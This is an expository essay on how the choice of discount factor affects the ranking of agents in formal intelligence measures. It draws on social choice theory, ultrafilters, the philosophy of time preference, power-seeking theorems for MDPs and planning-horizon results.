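One coefficient is negative, so the signs don't yet show whether A ranks higher at every γ. Multiplying by (1 − γ) + γ, which equals 1, changes the expression's form but not its value. Each new coefficient is the sum of two neighbouring old ones, as in Pascal's triangle, so 0.4, −0.2, 0.4 becomes 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4. All the coefficients are now positive, and so are the powers of γ and 1 − γ that they multiply, so A ranks higher at every γ.

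If A ranks higher at every γ between 0 and 1, repeating this step will eventually prove it, though it may take many repetitions if the agents nearly tie. For example, it takes 16 repetitions when the differences in reward are 1, −6, 10 and 1 (which can be scaled down so that the rewards fit between 0 and 1).

Evaluators who can't agree on a value for γ may still agree on a range. Foster and Mitra suggest that people who argue over whether a discount rate should be 5% or 8% may all accept that it lies between 1% and 25%, which puts γ between about 0.80 and 0.99. Everyone in that range ranks the steady agent above the exploring agent, but everyone with a γ of at least 0.999 ranks the exploring agent higher, so the ranking depends on which range the evaluators agree on.

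### Agreement among almost all evaluators

A very small violation can make dominance fail. Dietz and Matei (2015), in *Spaces for agreement*, address this problem for choices that involve both time and risk. They apply their method to climate policy, where economists have disagreed sharply about discounting. William Cline used a pure time preference rate of 0%, and William Nordhaus used 3%.

Dietz and Matei ran a model of the economy and climate 1,000 times with eight uncertain quantities, such as productivity growth and the damage from warming. They compared five policies, which limit carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to between 450 and 650 parts per million, with no new policy. None of the five dominates, even if evaluators must discount the future and not seek risk. Cutting emissions costs money in the early years, when the climate is still relatively mild, and it never pays off if the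 economy hardly grows.

The violations were tiny, however. Where a policy falls short of the alternative, Dietz and Matei measure the shortfall as a share of the total difference between the two options, and it was at most 0.4%. They conclude that only people with "extreme" preferences about time and risk would reject large cuts in emissions.

The strength of this result depends on what counts as extreme. If we consider time alone, the worst case for A is an evaluator whose weights drop most steeply at the cycles where A is behind. A still wins if the steepest drop between neighbouring cycles is at most (1/s − 1) times the gentlest, where s is the share of the violation.

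Over 10,000 cycles, the exploring agent almost dominates the steady one in this sense, with a violation of 0.4%. This guarantees that evaluators prefer it if their steepest drop in weight is at most about 244 times their gentlest. Geometric weights meet this condition only if γ is about 0.9994 or more. An evaluator with γ = 0.999 also prefers the exploring agent, but the guarantee doesn't cover this case. Over this many cycles, even such moderate discounting makes the weights drop about 22,000 times as steeply at the start as at the end.

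The same difficulty affects the climate result. For the limit of 450 parts per million, the guarantee allows a ratio of up to about 257, which has to cover attitudes to both time and risk. Nordhaus's 3% rate alone produces a ratio of about 1,000 over the 230 years for which the policies set emissions, so the guarantee doesn't establish that he would favour the policy, though he might.

### Averaging discount functions

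An evaluator who wants a complete ranking can average each agent's scores under several discount functions, but has to decide how much weight each function gets. Υ contains such an average, with weights that depend on the reference machine.

The average also depends on how the evaluator scales the functions. Suppose the evaluator gives equal weight to γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999. If each function's weights add up to 1, the exploring agent averages 0.78 and loses to the steady agent, which averages 0.9. If each function instead gives the current cycle a weight of 1, the function with γ = 0.9999 has a hundred times the total weight of the one with γ = 0.99, and the exploring agent wins easily.

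The average of different geometric functions isn't geometric. With γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 in equal shares, and a weight of 1 for the current cycle, the first four average weights are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. The second weight is 70% of the first, the third is 76% of the second, and the fourth is 81% of the third. This percentage keeps rising towards 90% because the less patient function shrinks faster, so the more patient one makes up a growing share of the average. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate is therefore a reason to discount the distant future at the lowest possible rate.

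Averaging over every γ between 0 and 1, with equal weight for each, produces two discount functions from earlier sections:

- If each function gives the current cycle a weight of 1, a reward t cycles away gets a weight of 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1.
- If each function's weights add up to 1, cycle k gets a weight of 1/k − 1/(k+1) = 1/(k(k+1)). This is quadratic discounting.

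An evaluator who tries to be neutral about γ in the second way therefore gives the exploring agent a score of 0.21. But weighting every γ equally favors short horizons, since half of the values between 0 and 1 have a horizon shorter than 2 cycles and only 1% have one longer than 100.

Averaging can also lead to time inconsistency. Dietz and Matei mention that hyperbolic discounting can result from combining people who each discount geometrically. Suppose a committee has one member with γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.9, and must choose between a reward of 0.6 in cycle 10 and one of 0.8 in cycle 11. The first member always prefers the 0.6 and the second always prefers the 0.8. If they average their discount weights in cycle 0, the later reward is worth more, 0.126 against 0.105. If they average again in cycle 10, the earlier reward is worth more, 0.6 against 0.56, although neither member's preference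 has changed.

The committee can stay consistent by keeping the average weights from cycle 0, but the patient member will then have more than 99% of the influence by cycle 10. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved more generally in 2015 that if a group's members discount at different rates and the group applies the same rule afresh at each date, any rule that respects unanimous preferences either is time-inconsistent or lets one member decide everything.

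### Letting discount functions vote

Voting avoids the problem of scaling because it uses only the order in which each discount function ranks the agents. Suppose three functions vote on three agents. Agent A earns rewards of 0.2, 0 and 1 in three cycles, B earns 0, 1 and 0, and C earns 0.05, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Voter | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.250 | 0.231 | A, B, C |
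| γ = 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.475 | B, C, A |
| γ = 0.75 | 0.763 | 0.750 | 0.781 | C, A, B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Majority rule therefore produces a cycle and no best agent.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that other voting rules can't fully escape such trouble. It concerns rules that turn the rankings of finitely many voters into one consistent ranking of at least three candidates. Two conditions seem reasonable:

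- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two.

If voters may rank the candidates in any way, the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the group's preferences always match those of one particular voter.

Some rankings of a given set of agents may be impossible. No discount function with positive weights prefers an agent that earns less than another in every cycle, for example. But if a rule has to work for any set of agents, the theorem's assumption that every combination of rankings is possible holds for any finite number of geometric voters. As in Grand-Clément and Petrik's construction, one can choose rewards that give each agent any desired value at each voter's γ. Adding the same rewards to every agent's and then scaling them all down by the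 same factor brings them between 0 and 1 without changing any vote.

Majority rule does give a consistent ranking if the order of every pair of agents reverses at most once as γ rises and the number of voters is odd. If the voter with the median γ prefers A to B, so does everyone with a higher γ or everyone with a lower γ, and together with the median voter they form a majority. The group's ranking is therefore the same as the median voter's and has no cycles.

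This condition holds if the lead in reward switches only once between each pair of agents, as it does when agents differ only in how long they explore and how much they earn afterwards. But the result is then the ranking of a single γ, and it depends on the choice of voters. The steady agent wins if the voters have γs of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and the exploring agent wins if they have γs of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999.

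### Infinitely many voters

Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that Arrow's theorem doesn't hold for infinitely many voters. Alexander uses their result to compare agents. He treats environments as voters and counts each one as a vote for the agent that earns the higher total reward in it. He considers only deterministic agents and environments, and only environments in which every agent's total reward is finite.

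To decide an election among infinitely many voters, one has to say which sets of voters are large enough to win. An ultrafilter is a collection of winning sets that meets four conditions:

- The empty set is not a winning set.
- Adding voters to a winning set gives another winning set.
- The voters that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
- For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all the other voters is a winning set.

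One way to meet these conditions is to let a single voter decide every election. An ultrafilter is free if no single voter forms a winning set. Then no finite group of voters can win, and changing finitely many votes never changes the result.

Majority rule violates the third condition, which prevents circles. In the example with three voters, any two voters form a winning set, but the three possible pairs have no voter in common. With an ultrafilter, the set of voters who prefer A to B, the set who prefer B to C, and the set who prefer C to A can't all be winning sets, because some voters would then have to hold all three preferences at once.

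Alexander proves that each ultrafilter yields exactly one result for every pair of agents A and B (A is more intelligent, B is, or they are equally intelligent) and that these results are consistent. He also proves a theorem about a simple kind of team, which copies its first member if the first observation in an environment is an even number and its second member if it is odd. If each member of one such team is more intelligent than the corresponding member of another, the first team is more intelligent than the second.

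The reason for this result is less appealing. Either the environments that start with an even number form a winning set, or those that start with an odd number do, so the team is exactly as intelligent as one of its members, however the other performs. The size of a win doesn't matter either, so earning 0.00001 more than a rival in an environment counts as much as earning 10,000 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that for every environment, there is another that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large.

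Alexander leaves discount functions out of the vote because he thinks discounting involves arbitrary choices with no known connection to intelligence. In his view, these choices can be built into the ultrafilter instead, which might, for example, favour environments whose rewards taper off exponentially. But someone still has to choose the ultrafilter, so this only moves the problem of how to weigh rewards at different times.

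By analogy, the voters could be evaluators who weight every cycle equally and have lifetimes of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under any free ultrafilter, the exploring agent then beats the steady one, because only finitely many evaluators favour the steady agent or rate the two equally. This method also satisfies both conditions from the previous section. Rearranging finitely many rewards changes only finitely many running totals, which gives a tie, and raising one reward raises every running total from that cycle on, which gives a win. The drawback is that no finite set of evaluators can affect the ranking, even one that includes every lifetime up to a billion cycles.

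Consider an agent whose rewards alternate between runs of ones and runs of zeros, with each run twice as long as the last. Compared with an agent that always receives 0.5, it ranks higher for infinitely many lifetimes, lower for infinitely many others, and equal for infinitely many more. Every free ultrafilter yields one of these three rankings, but which one depends on the ultrafilter.

Nobody can write down a free ultrafilter to settle such cases. Every proof that free ultrafilters exist relies on some form of the axiom of choice and doesn't construct one. Zame found the same difficulty with coin tosses. If each voter tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, A's probability of winning should be 1/2 by symmetry, but it can only be 0 or 1 because no finite number of votes affects the result. A's victory therefore can't have a probability, whereas sets constructed explicitly by the usual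 methods do. Alexander thinks this partly vindicates scholars who believe that nobody can define intelligence.

### Scores that include infinitesimals

Ultrafilters can produce scores as well as rankings. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen start from a case in which ordinary numbers seem too coarse. In their "Garden of Eden", an agent receives a reward of 1 at the start and loses that reward if it ever takes a forbidden action. One agent takes this action with 1% probability each turn, and another with 99% probability.

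After n turns, the expected totals are 0.99^n for the careful agent and 0.01^n for the other, so the careful agent is ahead after any finite number of turns. But over an endless future, both agents are certain to slip, so both expected totals are 0.

Alexander and Pedersen construct a reference machine on which this tie carries over to Υ. They allow negative rewards, so each environment has a counterpart with all its rewards negated. These two agents ignore their rewards, so whatever they earn in an environment, they lose in its counterpart. The machine gives an environment and its counterpart the same complexity, so their contributions to each agent's score cancel out. The only exception is the Garden, which has a complexity of 1 bit, while its counterpart has 2 bits. Both agents' scores are therefore (1/2 − 1/4) × 0 = 0.

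The proposed remedy is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals (numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive ordinary number). A hyperreal number represents a sequence of ordinary numbers. To compare two sequences, one checks which has the larger entry at each position, and a free ultrafilter determines the overall result from those comparisons. The agents' scores are then the sequences 0.99^n/4 and 0.01^n/4. Both are infinitesimal, but the first is larger at every position, so the careful agent ranks higher under any free ultrafilter.

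Alexander and Pedersen prove that this score differs from the ordinary one by at most an infinitesimal if expected total rewards stay between −1 and 1 at every stage. Its main use is therefore to break ties. They concede that their reference machine is contrived, but conjecture that similar ties exist, less obviously, with more familiar machines.

Discounting would also break this tie. At γ = 0.95, the careful agent's unscaled value in the Garden is 0.84, and the other agent's is 0.05. Alexander and Pedersen acknowledge this alternative but reply that Legg and Hutter had good reasons to avoid discount factors. The tie is still a drawback of avoiding them, since it arises only because the evaluator counts a slip in the distant future as much as an immediate one.

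The same number system can be used to score the agents in the running example. If N is the infinite hyperreal number that represents the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, the steady agent's total reward is 0.9N and the exploring agent's is N − 64. The late agent earns nothing for 1,000 cycles and then 1.0 per cycle, so its total is N − 1,000. The exploring agent therefore ranks first, the late agent second and the steady agent last. This ranking needs no discount function, and it separates the exploring and late agents, which tie on average reward.

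The choice of ultrafilter still matters for some simple pairs. If one agent earns 1, 0, 1, 0, … and another earns 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the first agent's total is 1 higher after every odd cycle and equal to the second's after every even cycle. The first agent ranks higher if the odd numbers form a winning set, and the two tie if the even numbers do.

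## Is patience a goal or part of intelligence?

Dominance tests, averages and votes are ways to rank agents while respecting evaluators' disagreement about how to weigh time. They would be unnecessary if one way of weighing time were correct, because evaluators could score every agent by that standard and count steeper discounting as a mistake. A single correct standard is plausible if patience is part of intelligence, but much less plausible if patience is part of what an agent wants.

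### Impatience as a taste

The view that impatience is not a failure of intelligence goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He argues that a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief that something exists, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. For example, someone who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent will stop wanting it once he learns that it doesn't. If neither fault is present, even preferring "my own acknowledg'd lesser good" to a greater one is not unreasonable.

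An agent that settles for the steady 0.9 may wrongly believe that exploring is never worthwhile, or it may want the later rewards but pursue them badly. Either would be a fault by Hume's test. But if the agent simply prefers early rewards, it passes the test.

Hume also explains why patience can look like reason. He thought some desires are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning, and that what we call strength of mind is calm desires prevailing over violent ones. He also thought impatience can do harm, since people often act against their known interest because near things affect them more strongly than distant ones.

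The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent that cares only about paperclips isn't stupid for making few staples. Likewise, if a discount function is part of a final goal, an impatient agent isn't stupid for neglecting the future.

The view that patience is a goal is easy to defend for artificial agents. Suppose a program computes the best policy from a model of its environment, a list of rewards and a value of γ. If its designer changes γ from 0.5 to 0.999, the program will start exploring, but it has no more information than before and plans no better, so it would be strange to say that the change made it more intelligent.

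However, the thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely. Consider an agent that receives a reward of 0.5 per cycle and can give up one cycle's reward to study, which raises every later reward by 0.005. Studying increases its total discounted reward only if its horizon exceeds 101 cycles. With γ = 0.95 the agent never studies. With γ = 0.999 it does, and after 80 cycles of study it receives 0.9 per cycle. Agents that have to acquire their own skills will therefore tend to be more capable if they are patient. This doesn't make patience part of intelligence, just as a love of chess isn't part of skill at chess, even though it leads people to practise.

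### The case against pure time preference

Unlike Hume, Sidgwick (1907) holds in *The Methods of Ethics* that the date alone is no reason for caring more about one moment than another. His principle is "that Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He makes exceptions for anything that happens to vary with time. A present good may be more certain than a future one, and a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if we will then have greater means or capacity for happiness.

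Sidgwick treats a person's good as a whole made up of parts whose size doesn't depend on when they occur. Similarly, he thinks no individual's good is more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. He finds both principles as self-evident as the axiom that adding equals to equals gives equal wholes. His standard for self-evidence is high, since he thinks even the duty to tell the truth needs a justification.

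In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) calls discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributes it to a weak imagination. Yudkowsky (2008) also rejects pure time preference, comparing it to racial discrimination. If importance falls by 5% a year, sparing one person from torture today is worth as much as sparing 168 people a century from now. At the same rate, one person in 1600 would be worth more than 1.2 billion people in 2008, which hardly anyone accepts.

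The backward version of the argument is weaker. A defender of discounting can let the weights fall in both directions from the present, so that people in 1600 also count for less. Nobody can help people in 1600, so this doesn't change any choice that anyone faces. The defender still has to answer the comparison with people a century from now directly, because it doesn't depend on how the past counts.

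Hume and Sidgwick disagree about whether something can be an agent's greater good if the agent, fully informed, doesn't prefer it. For people, happiness at each moment may be a measure of good that doesn't depend on time preference. But if an agent only maximises a weighted sum of rewards, it's hard to say what its good could be other than that sum. An evaluator who insists that a reward of 1 is equally good in every cycle is adding a claim about value, which the agent could understand perfectly without changing its preferences.

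Yudkowsky's complaint is also about fairness, but an unfair agent can be intelligent. Discounting could be morally wrong without making an agent's decisions worse in the sense that matters for intelligence.

Accepting Sidgwick's principle would not settle how to rank the agents in the running example either. An evaluator who accepts it can still discount for the risk that all rewards will stop. The steady agent still wins if that risk is 1% per cycle, and the exploring agent wins if it is 0.1%. But the principle does make the disagreement easier to resolve, because the size of the risk is a matter of fact.

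### Replies in defence of discounting

One defence is that equal concern for the future demands too much of the present. Ramsey's own rule for saving shows how much. He assumes that enjoyment has an upper limit, which he calls bliss, and that a community should save until it reaches or approaches that limit. At each moment, the best rate of saving satisfies

saving × marginal utility of money = bliss − current enjoyment,

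where the marginal utility of money is the extra enjoyment from spending one more pound. In his illustration, a family that spends £200 a year has a utility of 3, and bliss is 8. He finds that a family with an income of £500 should spend £200 and save £300.

John Maynard Keynes gave him a simple way to see why. If the family spends one more pound, it saves 1/300 less this year, which delays its whole approach to bliss by 1/300 of a year. During that time it has a utility of 3 instead of 8, so the delay reduces its utility by 5/300, or 1/60. Spending an extra pound adds about 1/60 when the family already spends £200, so the gain and the loss balance.

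Ramsey admits that saving 60% of income is far more than anyone would normally suggest. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999 that morality can't require such sacrifices from any one generation. But the absence of discounting isn't the only assumption behind the figure. Ramsey's rule also ignores wars and earthquakes that might destroy the savings, and he considers this its most serious omission. People may also be entitled to put themselves first to some extent, which would permit them to save less even if later enjoyment is just as valuable.

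Another defence appeals to what people choose. If they will give up £1.05 next year for £1 now, they seem to consider the future less important. Ramsey shows that this doesn't follow. Whatever their time preference, anyone who can borrow and lend at 5% will treat the two sums as equivalent, because they can exchange one for the other. With an interest rate r and a pure discount rate ρ, people who plan well arrange their spending so that the marginal utility of money falls by r − ρ per year. At 5% interest, someone with no time preference can satisfy this by becoming richer fast enough that each extra pound matters 5% less every year.

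The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a person may reasonably care less about a distant future self, because memories, plans and character change over the years and the two selves may have little in common. This justifies discounting for how much the person changes rather than for how much time passes, so it would not give an agent a reason to discount if its program and goals stayed the same for a million cycles.

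Discounting also lets us rank endless streams of rewards that we cannot rank when we weight all cycles equally, but any discount function with a finite total does this. None of these defences justifies a particular γ, and not everyone accepts the arguments that pure time preference is a mistake.

### Usefulness for almost any goal

In 2025, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a definition of intelligence that doesn't judge all agents by one fixed goal. Roughly, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are aims that serve almost any final goal. For example, a capable agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples will both gather energy, because energy helps to make either.

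She concludes that a very impatient agent would probably be relatively unintelligent, because it would rush to obtain what it values and neglect to amass energy. Intelligence should therefore usually rise with patience. The most patient agents might be an exception, because they might spend too much on ways of averting the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will be left, that are unlikely to work.

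A small model shows both effects. Several agents each start with one unit of energy. In every cycle, an agent spends part of its store, and the rest grows by 5%. Each agent's utility in a cycle is the logarithm of the energy it spends, so doubling its spending always adds the same amount of utility. An agent with a discount factor of γ does best by spending a fraction 1 − γ of its store each cycle.

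| Agent | Share spent per cycle | Store after 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95 | 5% | 0.78 |
| γ = 0.99 | 1% | 48 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.1% | 119 |
| Never spends anything | 0% | 132 |

The three agents that spend energy all follow the best possible plan for their own goals. But if we measure intelligence by stored energy, the agent with γ = 0.999 ranks far above the one with γ = 0.95, and the agent that hoards energy for ever and gets nothing from it ranks first. A supporter of Taylor's definition could correctly reply that 119 units are useful for more purposes than 0.78, but this is a difference in wealth, which the agent with γ = 0.95 knowingly gave up.

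Whether energy is useful for "almost any" goal also depends on which goals we count. If a goal's utility is proportional to the energy spent, and energy grows by 5% per cycle, saving a unit for one more cycle helps only if 1.05γ is greater than 1, which requires a γ above 0.952. If we sampled such goals with γ spread evenly between 0 and 1, saving would help fewer than 5% of them. If energy doubled every cycle, saving would help half of them. At 5% growth, gathering energy therefore qualifies as a convergent goal only if most of the goals we count are already patient, and to that extent the definition favours patience by construction.

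Patience isn't the only feature of a goal that can raise the score. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics but want to arrange matter in ways that make working quantum computers, without knowing it. They would gain powerful tools that agents with the same beliefs but other goals would miss. The definition is also hard to apply to a single decision, such as answering one question, because the agent has no later task to gather resources for. Taylor responds that tasks with many steps matter more, and she offers the definition as a starting point that may have conceptual problems.

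### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves related theorems that make the idea of usefulness for most goals precise. The paper studies finite MDPs with unspecified rewards. It takes any reward function and considers all the ways to redistribute its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if it is best for at least as many of these redistributions as the alternative is.

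Their result about options holds at every γ. Suppose everything an agent could do after going left has an exact copy, with different states, among the things it could do after going right. Under some further conditions on how the states connect, going right then tends to be optimal. The proof pairs up reward functions. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards between the original states and their copies gives a reward function that makes going right strictly better. Going left therefore can't be strictly better under more reward functions than going right.

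Patience still affects how strong this tendency is. Suppose left leads to a state that the agent can never leave. Right leads to a state where it can stay or move on to any of nine others, and each of those nine is also permanent. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the probability that right is the better choice is

1/2 + 9γ/22.

The formula follows from the average value of going right. The first state on the right has an average reward of 1/2, and the best of the ten averages 10/11. The agent receives the first reward once and the best one from then on, so the scaled average is (1 − γ)/2 + 10γ/11, which simplifies to the formula. Since the reward on the left is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it is lower equals this average. Going right is therefore better for 50% of reward functions at γ = 0, 70% at γ = 0.5 and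 about 90% at γ = 0.99.

Exact copies are rare. Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable theorem that requires copies only of the patterns an agent can settle into in the long run, but it covers only agents that maximise average reward. Such agents tend to end up where more of these patterns are available. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of patterns open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score. For γ close to but not equal to 1, it is only a conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources.

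The restriction matters because an agent that discounts also cares about the rewards on the way to its options. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the best scaled value an agent can achieve from it, leaving out that state's own reward and averaging over many reward functions. Suppose left leads to a state where the agent can stay or move to one other permanent state. Right leads into a corridor of five states, the last of which leads to ten permanent states. With the same random rewards as before, going left has a power of 2/3 at every γ. Going right has a power of 0.53 at γ = 0.5 and 0.77 at γ = 0.9, and exceeds left's power once γ is above about 0.80. An evaluator must therefore choose a discount factor before scoring agents by the power they gain.

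A very patient agent loses little from a wrong move it can undo, so its power depends mostly on choices it can't reverse. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its power in the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

These theorems support Taylor's definition less than they seem to. Turner and colleagues model highly intelligent agents as optimal policies and prove that such policies often seek power. Taylor reasons in the opposite direction, from gaining power to being intelligent. An optimal policy for an impatient goal is still optimal even if it gives up options. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

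### What competition selects for

Perhaps competition could settle the question. If patient agents eventually own almost everything, one might conclude that their way of weighing time is better.

Consider two savers, Ann with γ = 0.99 and Ben with γ = 0.95. Both get utility log c from consuming c in a period, and they agree on the probability of every event. Markets are complete, meaning they can trade claims to consumption in any period and under any circumstances. Let q be the probability of a particular event, and let p be today's price of a claim to one unit of consumption in period t if that event happens.

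A little more consumption at that point adds γ^t · q/c to a saver's expected utility, because the slope of log c is 1/c. In the best plan, this gain is proportional to the price, so

γ^t · q/c = λp,

where λ is the extra utility that one more unit of wealth would bring. Solving for c and dividing Ann's consumption by Ben's removes p and q, which are the same for both:

Ann's consumption / Ben's consumption = constant × (0.99/0.95)^t.

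The ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's grows by about 4.2% per period, and about 62-fold in 100 periods. If they start with equal wealth, Ben consumes five times as much as Ann at first, because he spends 5% of his wealth per period and she spends 1%. Ann's consumption catches up with his after about 39 periods, and after 100 she consumes about 12 times as much as he does. Ben's share of their combined wealth shrinks towards zero.

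Yet Ben has made no mistake. He had the same wealth as Ann and faced the same prices, so he could have bought her plan, but he preferred his own. Her plan would be as good as his by his weights only if it gave him about 2.3 times as much consumption in every period, and his would need to give about 12 times as much to match hers by her weights. Each chose the better plan by their own standard, and competition only measures which of them leaves more for later.

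The size of the patient saver's advantage depends on the market. In 1980, Robert Becker studied a model in which households can't borrow against future wages. In its long-run steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital, but the others still consume their wages.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved in 2006 that in complete markets with bounded total resources, discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. Patience can make up for false beliefs, so survival seems to test intelligence only when discount factors are equal, in which case more accurate beliefs win. Suppose Ann, with a discount factor of 0.99, and Ben, with 0.95, bet on tosses of a fair coin. Ann thinks the probability of heads is 60%, while Ben correctly thinks it is 50%. Each head multiplies the ratio of her consumption to his by (0.99/0.95) × (0.6/0.5), or 1.25, and each tail multiplies it by (0.99/0.95)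 × (0.4/0.5), or 0.83. One head and one tail multiply it by about 1.04, so Ann outlasts Ben despite her false belief. If she thought the probability was 65%, the combined factor would be about 0.99 and Ben would win.

Blume and Easley also found that incomplete markets may fail to favour accurate beliefs. Other kinds of competition can reward haste. In a contest that removes any agent with fewer than 50 points after 100 cycles, the steady agent survives with 90 and the exploring agent is eliminated with 36. The winner depends on when the contest removes the losers, so an evaluator can't use competition to decide which period to care about.

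### Telling impatience from incompetence

Even an evaluator who regards impatience as a taste has to be able to identify it. An agent that takes a reward of 0.9 in every cycle may prefer early rewards, expect to die soon, not know that exploring leads to higher rewards, or be unable to plan 80 steps ahead. All of these can produce the same behaviour, but only some are failures of intelligence.

Varying the task can separate some of the possible causes of an agent's failure to explore. If the agent explores once the evaluator offers it the choice directly, as "0.9 for ever" against "0.2 for 80 cycles and then 1.0", the earlier failure was probably due to poor planning. Beliefs about survival are harder to detect, because a 5% risk of death per cycle leads to the same choices as a pure time preference with a discount factor of 0.95.

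An agent's behavior over time may reveal whether it discounts the future because of a pure time preference or because it expects to die. Suppose an agent cares equally about every cycle it lives to see. It initially assigns a 90% probability to a 5% risk of death per cycle and a 10% probability to a 0.1% risk. At first it takes the steady 0.9. Each cycle it survives is evidence for the lower risk, and after about 100 cycles it starts exploring. An agent with a pure time preference of 0.95 would never switch. As with Hume's fruit, the desire for an early reward disappears along with the belief behind it. But this test fails if the agent is certain that the risk is 5%, because surviving will then never change its belief.

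### Planning with one discount factor for the sake of another

Reading γ from an agent's program also doesn't show whether its patience is a goal or part of its intelligence. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor used to evaluate an agent from the one the agent uses to plan. They show that an agent evaluated with a higher γ can do better by planning with a lower one, even with unlimited computing time.

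In their main experiment, they generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. For each MDP, they produced sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 records of an agent taking ten random actions. They estimated the rewards and transition probabilities from these records and calculated the best policy for the estimated model at various planning values of γ. They then measured each policy's performance in the true MDP, always at γ = 0.99.

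The best planning γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, well below 0.99, and increased with the amount of data. Five records contain only 50 steps, or two or three for each combination of state and action, so the estimated model is full of errors. A patient planner relies on long chains of predicted steps, where an error can make a bad route look excellent, while a planner with a low γ relies mainly on the next few steps.

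Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, the tendency of a flexible method to fit accidents in its data. At γ = 0, the agent just takes the highest immediate reward, so for fixed rewards without ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. As γ rises, the number of policies that are optimal for some set of transition probabilities grows or stays the same. In an MDP with ten states and two actions, this number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, unless the highest reward is available in every state. A low γ therefore limits the planner to fewer candidate policies.

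They also prove an upper limit on the loss, which has two parts. One comes from planning with the wrong γ and shrinks to zero as the planning γ approaches the true one. The other comes from errors in the model. It shrinks with more data, but contains the factor 2/(1 − γ)², which is 8 at γ = 0.5 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. The limit is too loose to predict the best γ, so the experiments are more convincing evidence.

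The effect also appeared when the agent had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times. In the RockSample benchmark, Jiang and colleagues let a search program simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each decision. Looking a moderate number of steps ahead always worked best, and the best number of steps grew with the number of simulations. If the model is accurate and the search is complete, a shorter horizon can't improve the result. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, examines that case, where planning less far ahead saves computation but may produce a worse plan.

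An agent that plans with γ = 0.6 may therefore be pursuing a goal with γ = 0.99 as well as its knowledge allows. Scoring it with γ = 0.6 would misjudge its goal. It may also outperform an agent that has the same goal but plans with γ = 0.99, so a shorter planning horizon can be a sign of good judgement. No fixed planning γ was best for every amount of data, but an agent can choose one by testing policies on data it has held back. When Jiang and colleagues tried this, the results were close to those of the best fixed value each time. Choosing the planning γ in this way is a skill, but the γ that measures success may still be a preference.

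### Patience and test scores in people

In people, patience and measured intelligence are weakly related. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined 24 studies in 2008 and found an average correlation of about −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting, the tendency to prefer smaller rewards sooner to larger ones later. People with higher test scores tended to discount less, but this correlation corresponds to only about 5% of the variation between people. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two random people has about a 57% chance of being the more patient.

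The correlation doesn't show why patience and intelligence test scores go together. A good working memory might help people solve test problems and keep a distant reward in mind. Children from wealthier families may get more education and have less need for money right away. People who have learned to distrust promises will also take the early payment, and their distrust may be justified.

Choices between sums of money are also an imperfect measure of time preference, as Ramsey's distinction between money and utility implies. Even an impatient person offered $100 today or $110 in a month may wait after calculating that waiting earns 10%, far more than a bank would pay. A person with an urgent bill may understand the offer equally well and still need the $100 now.

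A correlation between patience and intelligence also does not show whether patience belongs in the definition of intelligence. Researchers could measure the correlation only because they had already treated discounting and intelligence as separate. It describes people, whose patience and reasoning develop together in the same brains and families. It need not hold for artificial agents, because a designer can set an agent's discount factor and improve its planning separately.
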